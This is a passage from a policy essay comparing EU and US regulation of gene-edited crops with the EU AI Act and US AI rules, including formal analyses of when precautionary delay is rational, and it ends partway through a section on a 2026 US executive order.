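A plant cannot enter category 1, however small the change, if its developers intend it to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. The regulation's preamble gives resistant weeds, heavier spraying and harm to pollinators as reasons. The exclusion does not apply to an identical plant bred with radiation, so the new law is only partly product-based, although trade press coverage such as AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) described it that way.

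| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Crops with foreign genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | Edited plants that pass the test | All other edited plants without foreign genes | Most GM crops grown today |
| GM safety assessment | No | Yes, adapted to the plant | Yes |
| GM or NGT label | Seed only | Seed and food | Seed and food |
| National ban on planting | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| Use in organic farming | Banned | Banned | Banned |

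A developer who wants to sell a category 1 plant applies to EFSA, which has 30 working days to check whether the plant passes the test. The Commission then has another 30 to prepare its decision. A committee of national representatives gives an opinion but cannot block the decision. For these plants, the EU has therefore removed the step at which maize 1507 and many other GM crops stalled.

Category 2 plants still need authorisation, and governments can still deadlock over them, but the regulation makes the process lighter. EFSA must normally give its opinion on food and feed within six months, or four if the plant has a desirable trait such as drought tolerance or disease resistance. Herbicide-tolerant plants do not qualify for the faster timetable. Developers need to supply only the hazard data relevant to their plant, and they can skip environmental monitoring if they justify doing so.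 A renewed authorisation normally has no end date.

### The patent compromise

Patents were one of the hardest points in the negotiations. Conventional varieties in Europe usually have a weaker form of protection that lets other breeders use them to develop new ones. Small breeders feared that patents on edited plants would stop them from freely using some of this shared stock. In 2024 the European Parliament voted to ban patents on all edited plants.

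The final law allows patents, but not on traits or sequences that occur in nature or result from biological means, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026). A developer applying for category 1 status must list the patents it knows of and state whether it is willing to license any it owns on fair terms. Nobody verifies these statements. Patent owners and breeders are to draw up a voluntary code of conduct, and the Commission must study the effects of patents a year after the first products reach the market. Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026) notes that the Parliament rejected last-minute amendments to restrict patents further.

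Romano-Götsch of the European Patent Office argued in Science|Business' *Concerns about patentability of genetic traits linger* that restrictions could weaken the incentive to innovate and encourage companies to keep their methods secret. The compromise leaves that disagreement open, since it requires the Commission to collect evidence but to propose a remedy only "where appropriate".

### Arguments over the cut-off

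Opponents object most to the loss of traceability. Luigi Tozzi of the consumer group Safe Food Advocacy Europe told AgNavigator that the law would create a category of "invisible and undetectable NGT plants". Farmers can avoid category 1 plants because seed bags must carry the label "NGT-1" and an identification number, and a public database will list the plants. Food made from them needs no such label, so shoppers can avoid them only by buying organic food, which may still contain accidental traces. The lack of a food label also makes harm harder to discover. If an edited wheat caused a new allergy, investigators could identify the farms that had bought the seed but would struggle to find out who had eaten the bread.

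Opponents also consider the scientific basis for the cut-off weak. In 2023 the French agency ANSES criticised the Commission's proposed criteria, arguing that similar DNA changes did not guarantee similar risks. EFSA replied in 2024 that conventional breeding already produces changes of these types and numbers, and that this justified treating the plants as equivalent to conventionally bred ones.

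EFSA's reply supports the category better than the exact numbers. A single changed nucleotide can alter a plant's chemistry, while 30 changes may have no noticeable effect, so the number of changes doesn't measure risk. The limits describe what conventional breeding can produce, and the case for their safety rests on breeding's long record. That record is good but not perfect. Sweden, for example, banned a toxic potato in the 1980s. If editing changes a food's composition significantly, the EU's separate law on novel foods still requires a safety assessment.

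Supporters expect the law to bring crops that Europe's old procedure made too expensive. The Brussels Times lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize among the products on sale or well advanced outside the EU. Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, called the vote a landmark, according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. A check that takes about three months should especially help small developers, since high approval costs had favoured large companies and major crops. It is uncertain how many useful varieties will follow, because drought tolerance and yield depend on many genes and are harder to improve than single-gene traits.

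A group of German organic breeders, food businesses and others has already sued the Parliament and the Council over the new rules. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, from a site that campaigns against GM crops, summarises their grounds, which include the equivalence test, the lack of labels, patents and the precautionary principle. Their lawyer, Gerd Winter, concedes that the court may not hear the case, since private parties must normally show that a law affects them individually. Slovakia filed a separate case, which GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September 2026. Member states do not have to show that a law affects them individually, so judges will probably have to consider at least some of the arguments.

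England, which wrote its own gene-editing rules after Britain left the EU, has had a similar dispute. A judge ruled against ministers, and the High Court was due to consider the remedy in November 2026, according to Case (2026), *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*.

### The American rule and its annulment

The US Department of Agriculture had less trouble with gene editing at first, partly by accident, because its rules covered engineered plants and fungi mainly if they involved a plant pest. Developers could ask whether a product needed a permit by sending the department an "Am I Regulated?" inquiry. In 2016 the department told a scientist at Pennsylvania State University that his edited mushroom, which browns more slowly, did not need one.

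In May 2020 the department replaced these rules with one called SECURE. According to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), it was the first complete revision since 1987. The rule exempted certain plants that conventional breeding could also have produced, such as a plant with one deletion or one changed nucleotide. Developers could decide for themselves whether a plant qualified, or ask for written confirmation. The department screened other plants for a plausible pest risk and released those that had none from regulation.

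The rule also eliminated some repetitive reviews. Before it, officials examined each newly engineered plant separately, even if it closely resembled one they had already cleared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology* (2023). The department reported that certain reviews averaged about 41 days under the new rule.

Reactions were mixed. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and edited plants would escape any oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) also quotes the trade association for feed and grain companies, which feared that the rules would provide too little transparency and disrupt trade. Its members would have to answer foreign buyers' questions about plants that nobody had reported to the government.

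The National Family Farm Coalition and other groups sued. On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the rule because the department had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give adequate reasons for their rules. The court did not find that any exempted plant had caused harm. Its order restored the earlier rules, and in June 2025 the department amended the federal code to match.

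The department has not yet settled on a replacement. It planned an interim rule for 2026 that would exempt some low-risk plants, but had not published one by March, according to the Congressional Research Service. In May it asked the public whether its plant-pest rules should distinguish between engineered and conventional organisms at all. Meanwhile, it continues to clear engineered plants one by one. In October 2026 it cleared a marigold engineered to have red flowers (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Deregulates African Marigold Engineered to Produce Red Flowers*).

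### How a law can allow for its own correction

The American department could change its rules because it had written them itself. It amended them six times between 1988 and 2005, and from 1993 it let developers of some familiar crops notify it of a field trial instead of applying for a permit. The European consumer federation had proposed much the same thing a year earlier. The EU simplified its own procedure for some field trials in 1994, but not the procedure for selling a crop. Only the Parliament and the Council could change the directive's lists of techniques that counted as genetic modification and those that were exempt. The American rules could be changed faster but were less secure, because a court can annul an agency's rule for poor reasoning more easily than it can annul an act of Congress.

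The 2026 regulation gives the Commission some of this flexibility. The Commission may change the numerical limits for category 1 if new science shows that they no longer match what nature or conventional breeding can produce. It must publish a report with its evidence, and the Parliament or the Council can veto the change within two months. But the Commission cannot change the list of excluded traits, so if a third trait proved as troublesome as herbicide tolerance, the EU would need a new law to exclude it.

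The regulation also requires the Commission to report on how the law is working three to seven years after the first decision on an edited plant, and to carry out a full evaluation two to three years after that report. If the first decision comes in late 2028, the evaluation is due between late 2033 and late 2038. No part of the law expires if the Commission is late.

Experience with such duties is mixed. The Commission missed a report it owed under the 2001 directive, but it met the 2021 deadline for its study on gene editing. For that study, the member states had asked a specific question about a problem that a court ruling had made urgent, and they wanted to act on the answer.

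A review also needs data. The Commission plans to monitor the new plants through indicators, seed catalogues, case studies and scientific literature. Because food from category 1 plants will not be labelled, the Commission will find it much easier to count the varieties on sale than to study their effects on the people who eat them.

Court challenges have pushed policy in different directions. The 2018 ruling made European rules stricter, and the 2024 ruling made American rules stricter for some plants, while in the maize 1507 case the judges criticised the Commission for delay. Judges can make officials follow the law and explain their decisions, but they cannot design a better rule. After both the 2018 and 2024 rulings, developers had to work under rules that predated CRISPR.

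### Why easing the rules took 34 years

The consumer federation's condition gave regulators no agreed measure of sufficient experience, no date for deciding whether they had it, and no obligation to act once they did. When public opposition grew in the late 1990s, governments had strong reasons to avoid the question. By 2010, the EU's research programme had found no special risk in genetic modification, but this did not oblige anyone to change the law.

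Europe's restrictions also limited what it could learn from growing the crops at home. Most evidence about commercial planting came from the Americas, where climates, farms and pesticide rules differ. Those differences were a fair reason for caution about environmental effects but a weaker one for caution about food safety, since people digest the same food in much the same way on both sides of the Atlantic.

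Gene editing changed the politics because it let breeders alter plants in the laboratory without adding foreign genes, as earlier techniques usually had. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, Europeans were much more willing to accept an apple tree with a gene from a wild apple than one with a gene from another species. The 2026 law makes nearly the same distinction. The old law was also hard to enforce for edited plants, which gave governments a practical reason to act that they had never had with older GM crops.

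As a result, the EU relaxed its rules for gene-edited plants, which have a shorter commercial record than crops with foreign genes. The latter remain under the old laws, although they have supplied most of the experience since 1992. The regulation's preamble states that they might carry specific risks and that there is "no indication" that the requirements for them need to change at present.

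## When is it rational to delay a technology whose risks are uncertain?

A government that delays a technology gives up its benefits for a time, in the hope of learning about its risks before it is too late. Europe learned much more from some of its delays over GM crops than from others. The British farm trials answered a specific question about wildlife, while most of the wait over maize 1507 produced no new knowledge. A simple calculation shows why the amount learned matters. Some philosophers and risk analysts reject such calculations when the possible harm is extreme, and GM crops are one of their main test cases.

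### A rule for delay

Suppose a government can allow a technology now or wait while scientists study it. The technology might cause a serious harm that nobody could undo. Waiting prevents that harm only if the danger is real and the research reveals it in time, so delay pays if

p × q × H > D × b

- p is the chance that the technology would cause the harm.
- q is the chance that the delay would reveal a real danger in time.
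- H is the size of the harm.
- D is the length of the delay in years.
- b is the benefit forgone each year.

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the rule. Let p be 2% and b be 1, so that H counts years of lost benefit. A five-year delay then gives up 5 years of benefit. If q is 50%, the delay has a 1% chance of preventing the harm, so it is justified only if H exceeds 500.

| Chance that the delay reveals a real danger (q) | Length of delay | Harm must exceed |
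|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 years | 500 |
| 5% | 5 years | 5,000 |
| 5% | 22 years | 22,000 |
| 0% | Any | No harm is large enough |

Regulators can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop waiting. If H is 1,000 and p is 2%, the expected harm is 20, so another year of delay is justified only if it adds more than 5 percentage points to q. A year of well-designed trials might add that much, but a year spent waiting for a committee vote would not. Reassuring results also weaken the case for more delay. If a study that had a 50% chance of detecting the danger finds nothing, p falls from 2% to about 1%.

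The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping options open has a value of its own when a choice is irreversible and better information may arrive later, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains. For example, a government that preserves a rainforest can still log it later, whereas logging it is permanent. When a government can reverse its decision, it can allow a product and learn from its use instead of waiting. Food companies could recall taco shells containing StarLink maize, but nobody can recall a gene that has spread among wild plants.

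The rule leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Later benefits.** A government that stops a technology after a warning also loses its future benefits, so H should be the harm minus those benefits.
- **False alarms.** Research can wrongly suggest a danger and prompt a ban, as Séralini's rat study did in Kenya.
- **Learning from use.** Some effects appear only on working farms, so a limited release may teach more than a complete ban.
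- **Other countries.** Europe could learn from American fields while keeping its own closed, but its ban could not prevent a harm that spread from those fields.

The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Leonelli (2022), in *Transatlantic Divergencies in the Regulation of Uncertain Risks*, argues that American regulators broadly aim for the greatest net benefit, whereas EU regulators may seek more protection than a cost-benefit test would support and may consider public opinion and who bears the risk. On this view, both systems rest on value judgments as well as science.

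The most serious practical difficulty is that nobody may know p. If the true figure is 0.02% instead of 2%, the threshold rises from 500 to 50,000. The rule cannot supply p, but it can show which assumptions a decision depends on.

### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that weighing costs and benefits makes no sense when the possible harm is total. They use "ruin" to mean a loss that allows no recovery, like that of a gambler with no money left to bet.

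"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)", a 2014 paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, argues for applying the precautionary principle only to ruin on a very large scale, such as human extinction, and using ordinary risk management for everything else. It considers nuclear power acceptable in small amounts because accidents stay local. It calls for severe limits on GM crops because the plants reproduce, can cross with wild relatives and end up in almost everyone's food.

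They treat ruin as an infinite harm because it lasts forever. Any chance above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They add that small risks accumulate when society keeps taking them. If each exposure carries an independent chance ε of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is

(1 − ε)^n

If each exposure carries a 0.1% risk of ruin, the chance of surviving 1,000 exposures is about 37%. Taleb and colleagues use the example of a one-in-ten-thousand risk, for which the chance of survival is about 90% after 1,000 exposures and 37% after 10,000. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

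The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to GM crops only if ε is above zero. Taleb and colleagues accept that some risks are practically zero, since life has survived trillions of natural variations. They don't describe in detail how a GM crop could end civilisation. They argue that they don't need to, because people can tell from a system's connections that harm could spread globally, even if they don't yet know what form it would take. The Parrott Lab, a plant science group at the University of Georgia, objects that the argument leaves out biological constraints. The lab takes the feared scenario to be that one GM crop replaces the world's food supply and a new disease then destroys it.

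Taleb and colleagues answer such objections by saying that a gambler who wants to know the odds at roulette doesn't ask a carpenter. Gelman (2015), a statistician generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective, liked this answer. The economist Jayson Lusk, co-author of the Vermont labelling study, objected in a passage quoted in Grist's *Dealing with the rational fear about GMOs and global catastrophe* that the probability expert has to know how many numbers the wheel has and whether it is balanced. Lusk's point seems right, because only biological evidence can establish whether a particular plant has the positive ε from which the probability argument starts.

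Treating the harm as infinite makes this problem worse. If a ban on GM crops also had some tiny chance of contributing to ruin, perhaps through famine and war, the expected loss would be infinite with or without the ban, and comparing the two would give no reason to prefer either. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the famine argument, blaming hunger on bad economic and farm policies. They may be right about most hunger today, but under their own method they cannot ignore a risk just because it is small.

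The survival formula also assumes that exposures are independent and equally risky. If the danger lies in one inserted gene, planting that gene on a thousand farms counts as a single exposure, and the chance of survival stays at 99.9%. The risk may also fall as scientists learn. If the first exposure carried a 0.1% risk and each exposure made the next one 1% less risky, the chance of survival would level off at about 90%.

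If the same gene is planted everywhere, any failure would happen everywhere at once. This is a good reason to limit how quickly one variety spreads, but it applies to conventional crops too. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most conventionally bred hybrids shared a trait that made them vulnerable to it.

### Is conventional breeding any safer?

The case for singling out GM crops holds only if conventional breeding doesn't carry the same risk. Taleb and colleagues argue that traditional breeders make small changes whose bad results die out locally, whereas genetic engineers make sudden changes that companies spread around the world.

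Conventional breeding has produced harmful food. The National Academies' *Unintended Effects from Breeding* (2004) describes the Lenape potato, which growers had to withdraw because it contained dangerous levels of a natural toxin. Some insect-resistant celery gave farm and grocery workers severe rashes. When breeders crossed two species of potato, the offspring contained a toxin that neither parent produced. But all these harms were local and could be stopped, so they don't show that conventional breeding could cause ruin.

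The biologist Trevor Charles asked Taleb and colleagues which breeding methods they meant to include. Their *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014) cites a National Academies ranking of methods by how likely they are to cause unintended genetic effects. Mutation breeding ranked as the most likely, followed by inserting genes from distantly related species. But using *Agrobacterium* to insert a gene from a close relative ranked as less likely than an ordinary cross between closely related species.

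The ranking therefore does not separate genetic engineering from conventional breeding. Taleb and colleagues answer that the ranking covers genetic changes and might look different for effects on ecosystems. They also argue that mutation breeding mostly makes changes that could occur naturally. These are fair points, but they require comparing degrees of risk, which the ruin argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

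Grist reaches a similar conclusion from the history of life. About 2.5 billion years ago, microbes evolved that released oxygen, which was poisonous to much of life at the time and may have killed most of it. Natural, gradual change can therefore cause a global catastrophe. Every method of breeding might carry some tiny risk of ruin, and people have to eat, so the useful comparison is between the risks of different methods.

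The ruin argument is stronger where experts can describe a credible route to global and permanent harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though experts disagree about its probability. Their argument depends on the precautionary principle being a general principle of international law, a question the WTO panel on GM crops declined to decide.

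### When to plan for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more limited rule in 2006. It builds on maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first option because 6 is better than 5, even if the second would almost certainly yield 15. As a general rule this is far too cautious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only when four conditions hold:

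- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

Buying insurance fits these conditions well, since most people would give up a little money to avoid losing everything in a fire. Gardiner thinks climate change fits them too.

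A philosophical objection to applying the rule to GM crops is that the crops may prevent serious harm to millions of people, in which case decision-makers should care a great deal about the potential gains. Golden Rice, for example, is meant to help children who lack vitamin A. If refusing it leaves some of those children without help, the cautious option also has an unacceptable outcome. Taleb and colleagues reply that there are other remedies, such as adding vitamins to ordinary food. How far this answers the objection depends on whether those remedies reach the children who need them.

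The same type of crop can therefore meet Gardiner's condition about gains in one country and fail it in another. Insect-resistant maize would add little to the harvest in much of northern Europe but could add a great deal in a poor, hot country. The condition about realistic outcomes weakens the case against GM crops everywhere, because decades of research have found no sign of a coming catastrophe. The philosopher Hopster explains that this condition keeps far-fetched doomsday stories from triggering precaution.

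*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single formula captures what people mean by precaution and offers a set of practices from navigation as a better guide.

### Can precaution forbid everything?

Like Wiener and Rogers, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle undermine themselves. As Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, summarises his view, governments following the principle regulate a possible harm but ignore the harm that regulation may do. If a government must avoid every step that might cause serious harm, it can neither allow nor ban Golden Rice. Times Higher Education's *Make plans on the hoof* even argues that precaution requires developing GM crops, because hardier plants might stop hungry people from destroying wildlife in a future food crisis.

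Sunstein suspects people overlook this contradiction because they mind losses more than missed gains and assume natural things are safe. They then pay more attention to a new risk from a GM crop than to an existing disease the crop might reduce.

The philosopher Daniel Steel has developed a version of the precautionary principle that avoids the contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a rule with three adjustable parts: how serious the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take. The same rule must not also recommend against that precaution. If several precautions pass, the government should choose the cheapest.

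A rule that bans anything that could conceivably cause serious harm would ban Golden Rice, but it would also forbid that ban, because withholding the rice could leave children deficient in vitamin A. Requiring credible scientific evidence of harm removes the contradiction. There is plenty of evidence that vitamin A deficiency harms children and no comparable evidence that the rice does, so the revised rule would not justify a ban. It would justify withdrawing the Lenape potato, because chemists had measured the toxin and people could easily eat other potatoes. When insects might become resistant to a Bt crop, the rule would justify refuges rather than a ban if refuges would work, because they cost less.

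Steel's version answers Sunstein's charge of incoherence, but it makes precaution depend heavily on evidence. When a technology is new and the evidence is equally thin on both sides, the rule may offer little guidance. Governments still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and people who disagree about GM crops are likely to disagree about that too.

### Warnings that governments ignored

Advocates of early action also appeal to history. In 2001 the EU's European Environment Agency published 14 case studies of hazards and drew 12 lessons from them. In most cases, governments had ignored early warnings. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* lists consequences including hundreds of thousands of deaths from a cancer caused by asbestos and the collapse of fisheries in Canada, California and Scotland. The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*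 (2013) added cases such as leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan and a pesticide that made many male workers infertile.

A collection of disasters cannot show how often warnings are right. The agency acknowledged that its first volume lacked false alarms, and the second volume examined 88 alleged ones. It found that only four were clearly false alarms: a 1971 scare over maize blight, the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, and food irradiation. In about 30 of the others, the risk was real, according to Irish Environment.

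Four out of 88 is not the general rate of false alarms, however. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of the agency, explains in an article published by the Cambridge Network that a case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists were now highly confident that the risk was low. The agency's reviewers put both GM crops and the MMR vaccine among the cases where "the jury is still out", although large studies had by then found no link between the vaccine and autism. The scare had led some parents to refuse the vaccine, leaving their children exposed to measles.

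Steel concludes more carefully from this history that governments often made serious errors by regulating too late. He also finds that in many supposed cases of excessive caution, they had not regulated at all or had done something mild, such as requiring a warning label on saccharin. He attributes this to politics, because influential companies gain from a product now while its harms are uncertain or distant. Europe's policy on GM crops is an exception, since campaigners prevailed for decades over seed companies and the main farm unions.

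Many of the agency's cases also differ from GM food in what people knew at the time. A British factory inspector reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type in common use until 1999. Evidence of harm kept accumulating, so p rose while governments waited. With GM food, p fell as researchers looked for harm over three decades. The British farm trials did find harm to wildlife, and the government acted within months.

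## Do today's AI rules repeat the split over GM crops?

The EU made seed companies wait for permits, but its main AI law lets companies sell nearly all AI products without a government decision. The United States has no comparable federal law, and the White House says it wants to keep regulation light. But in June 2026 the US government made a company withdraw two of its most advanced models.

### What the EU AI Act covers

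The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) divides the Act's rules on uses of AI into four levels of risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them unfairly because of the score. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses. For some other uses, such as chatbots, companies only have to tell people they are dealing with AI. The remaining uses, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties.

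Most high-risk uses appear on a list that includes hiring, marking exams, assessing credit and examining asylum claims. An AI system also counts as high-risk if it keeps a product safe and EU law already requires an outside check of that product, as it does for many medical devices. The company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and test the system's accuracy and security. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites an estimate, based on the Commission's first draft, that high-risk systems make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

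Because the rules depend on how software is used, they can treat similar software differently. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* gives an example from schools. The Act allows software that adapts lessons to a pupil's results, subject to the high-risk requirements, but bans software that infers pupils' emotions.

The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Every developer must document its model, publish a summary of the training material and have a copyright policy. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

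### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are simple calculations such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates the total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold. Doubling both figures raises the total to 2.4 × 10^25, which is above it.

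A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. It can change the threshold without a new law, as it can with the limits for gene-edited plants.

In the terms used for crops, the threshold is process-based, because it depends on how a company made the model. The usual advantage of such a trigger is that officials can know how much computing a company used before anyone knows what the model can do. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, point to the usual weakness when they argue that a compute threshold misses harmful systems that need less computing and catches harmless ones that need a lot, such as climate models. The EU threshold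 would not catch a climate model, because it applies only to general-purpose models. Missing harmful systems is harder to avoid, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training.

Wang and Barocas cite the EU's GM law as a warning, writing that seed producers responded to it by turning to radiation and chemicals, which can produce similar traits outside the GM rules. This history is doubtful, because breeders had used those methods since the 1940s, long before the law existed. But the law did leave a way around it, as does a compute threshold. Wang and Barocas would still accept a technical trigger if a risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, if rules on uses cannot practically deal with it, and if the benefits outweigh the harm.

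In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht objects to product-based rules. The knowledge that makes a model a good tutor can also help a criminal, so a regulator who looks at one use at a time cannot weigh the benefit against the risk. Product rules also tend to miss models that a company uses only internally. Leicht would regulate the developers and the resources they need, such as computing power. The EU AI Act combines both approaches, which Leicht considers confusing and burdensome for general-purpose systems.

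Even the Act's rules on uses depend partly on process, because they apply only to AI. The Act covers a bank's system for scoring borrowers if the system learned from past loans, but not if it is a fixed formula that the bank's staff wrote, even though the two may reject the same people.

### What the omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. The Parliament approved the AI part by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The table gives the dates that now apply.

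| Part of the Act | Trigger | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Product-based | No sale or use for the banned purpose | 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on sexual images | Product-based | No tools meant for making them, and safeguards in other tools | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses | Product-based | Assessment before sale, usually by the company itself | 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) |
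| High-risk AI in regulated products | Product-based | Assessment under the law for that product | 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) |
| Chatbots and AI-made media | Product-based | Disclosure and marking | 2 August 2026 (marking by older systems: 2 December 2026) |
| General-purpose models | Mainly product-based | Documentation | 2 August 2025 |
| Models with systemic risk | Mainly process-based | Notice, testing and risk reduction | 2 August 2025 |

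The regulation attributes the postponement to delays on the government side. Companies were waiting for technical standards that turn the Act's broad requirements into specific tests, and some member states had not set up their supervisors. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the completion of the standards, with a final deadline, but the adopted text sets fixed dates. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

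Many high-risk systems will be exempt for longer. If a company sold at least one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling more units without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The omnibus also moves most AI in machinery from the Act to the machinery law. It narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude features that only improve convenience or performance.

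Other changes made the Act stricter. New bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer breaks the rule by selling a tool meant for this purpose, or a general image tool that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, also gained powers to inspect and fine companies whose AI systems run on their own general-purpose models.

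The Regulatory Review criticised the Commission for proposing to rewrite the Act months before companies had to comply, without full consultation or an impact assessment. It also objected to a plan to stop registering systems that companies had exempted from the high-risk rules because the systems do only minor or preparatory tasks. The adopted regulation kept the register but shortened the entries.

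The EU also missed its own deadlines for GM crops, but that delay kept maize 1507 out of European fields because a crop could not go on sale without an official decision. Companies can sell AI systems without such a decision, so official delay has instead given them more time to sell systems that do not meet the new requirements.

### Is the Act precautionary?

*Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Meyers, 2025) mentions calls for the EU to reconsider its "precautionary approach to risk" but concludes that the Act is not excessively precautionary. That judgment depends on which version of the precautionary principle is applied. The EU's GM law follows the strongest version by requiring official consent before planting or sale, while the AI Act requires no comparable consent.

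For most high-risk uses, the company assesses its own system, declares that it complies and enters it in an EU database. Of the uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an assessment by an outside body. AI in a regulated product may also need an outside check, done by a technical body applying the law for that product. National governments do not vote on individual AI systems as they do on GM crops.

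The EU's procedure for high-risk AI is therefore closer to the American treatment of GM food than to the European one, because the FDA also leaves the safety comparison to the developer. The main difference is that the EU requires the AI assessment, prescribes what it must cover and can demand to see it. Most breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

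The Act also accepts some risk. Meyers points out that developers of models with systemic risk must "mitigate" the risk, not eliminate it, and that a high-risk system may go on sale if the remaining risk is acceptable. These rules fit a weaker version of the precautionary principle. The duties for the largest models fit it especially well, because nobody knows how likely the most serious harms are.

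The bans have grounds other than precaution. The EU forbids social scoring because legislators consider it wrong, and better evidence about its effects would not necessarily change their minds. The ban on sexual images came after the harm was already widespread.

A law can be demanding without being precautionary in the sense that applied to GM crops. Assessments cost money, and Meyers reports that technology companies have sometimes slowed or paused the release of AI features in Europe, partly because of the AI Act.

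### American federal and state rules

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told agencies to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI.

States had meanwhile begun to pass their own laws. Colorado adopted one in 2024 that, like the EU Act, singles out "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. Texas banned a few uses, including systems designed to encourage self-harm. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause critical harm. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers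 to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Both laws therefore use a process-based trigger, and its consequence is much the same because neither requires a permit before release.

The federal government has tried to stop such laws. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the outcome depends on Congress and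 the courts.

Congress overrode Vermont's GM labelling law with a national standard. The moratorium that the Senate rejected would have blocked state AI laws without creating a federal standard.

### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

In spring 2026 the White House began to consider checking AI models before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, a law and policy forum. In May Trump cancelled the signing of an early draft order over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. He signed a revised order on 2 June.

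The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It requires agencies to develop classified tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

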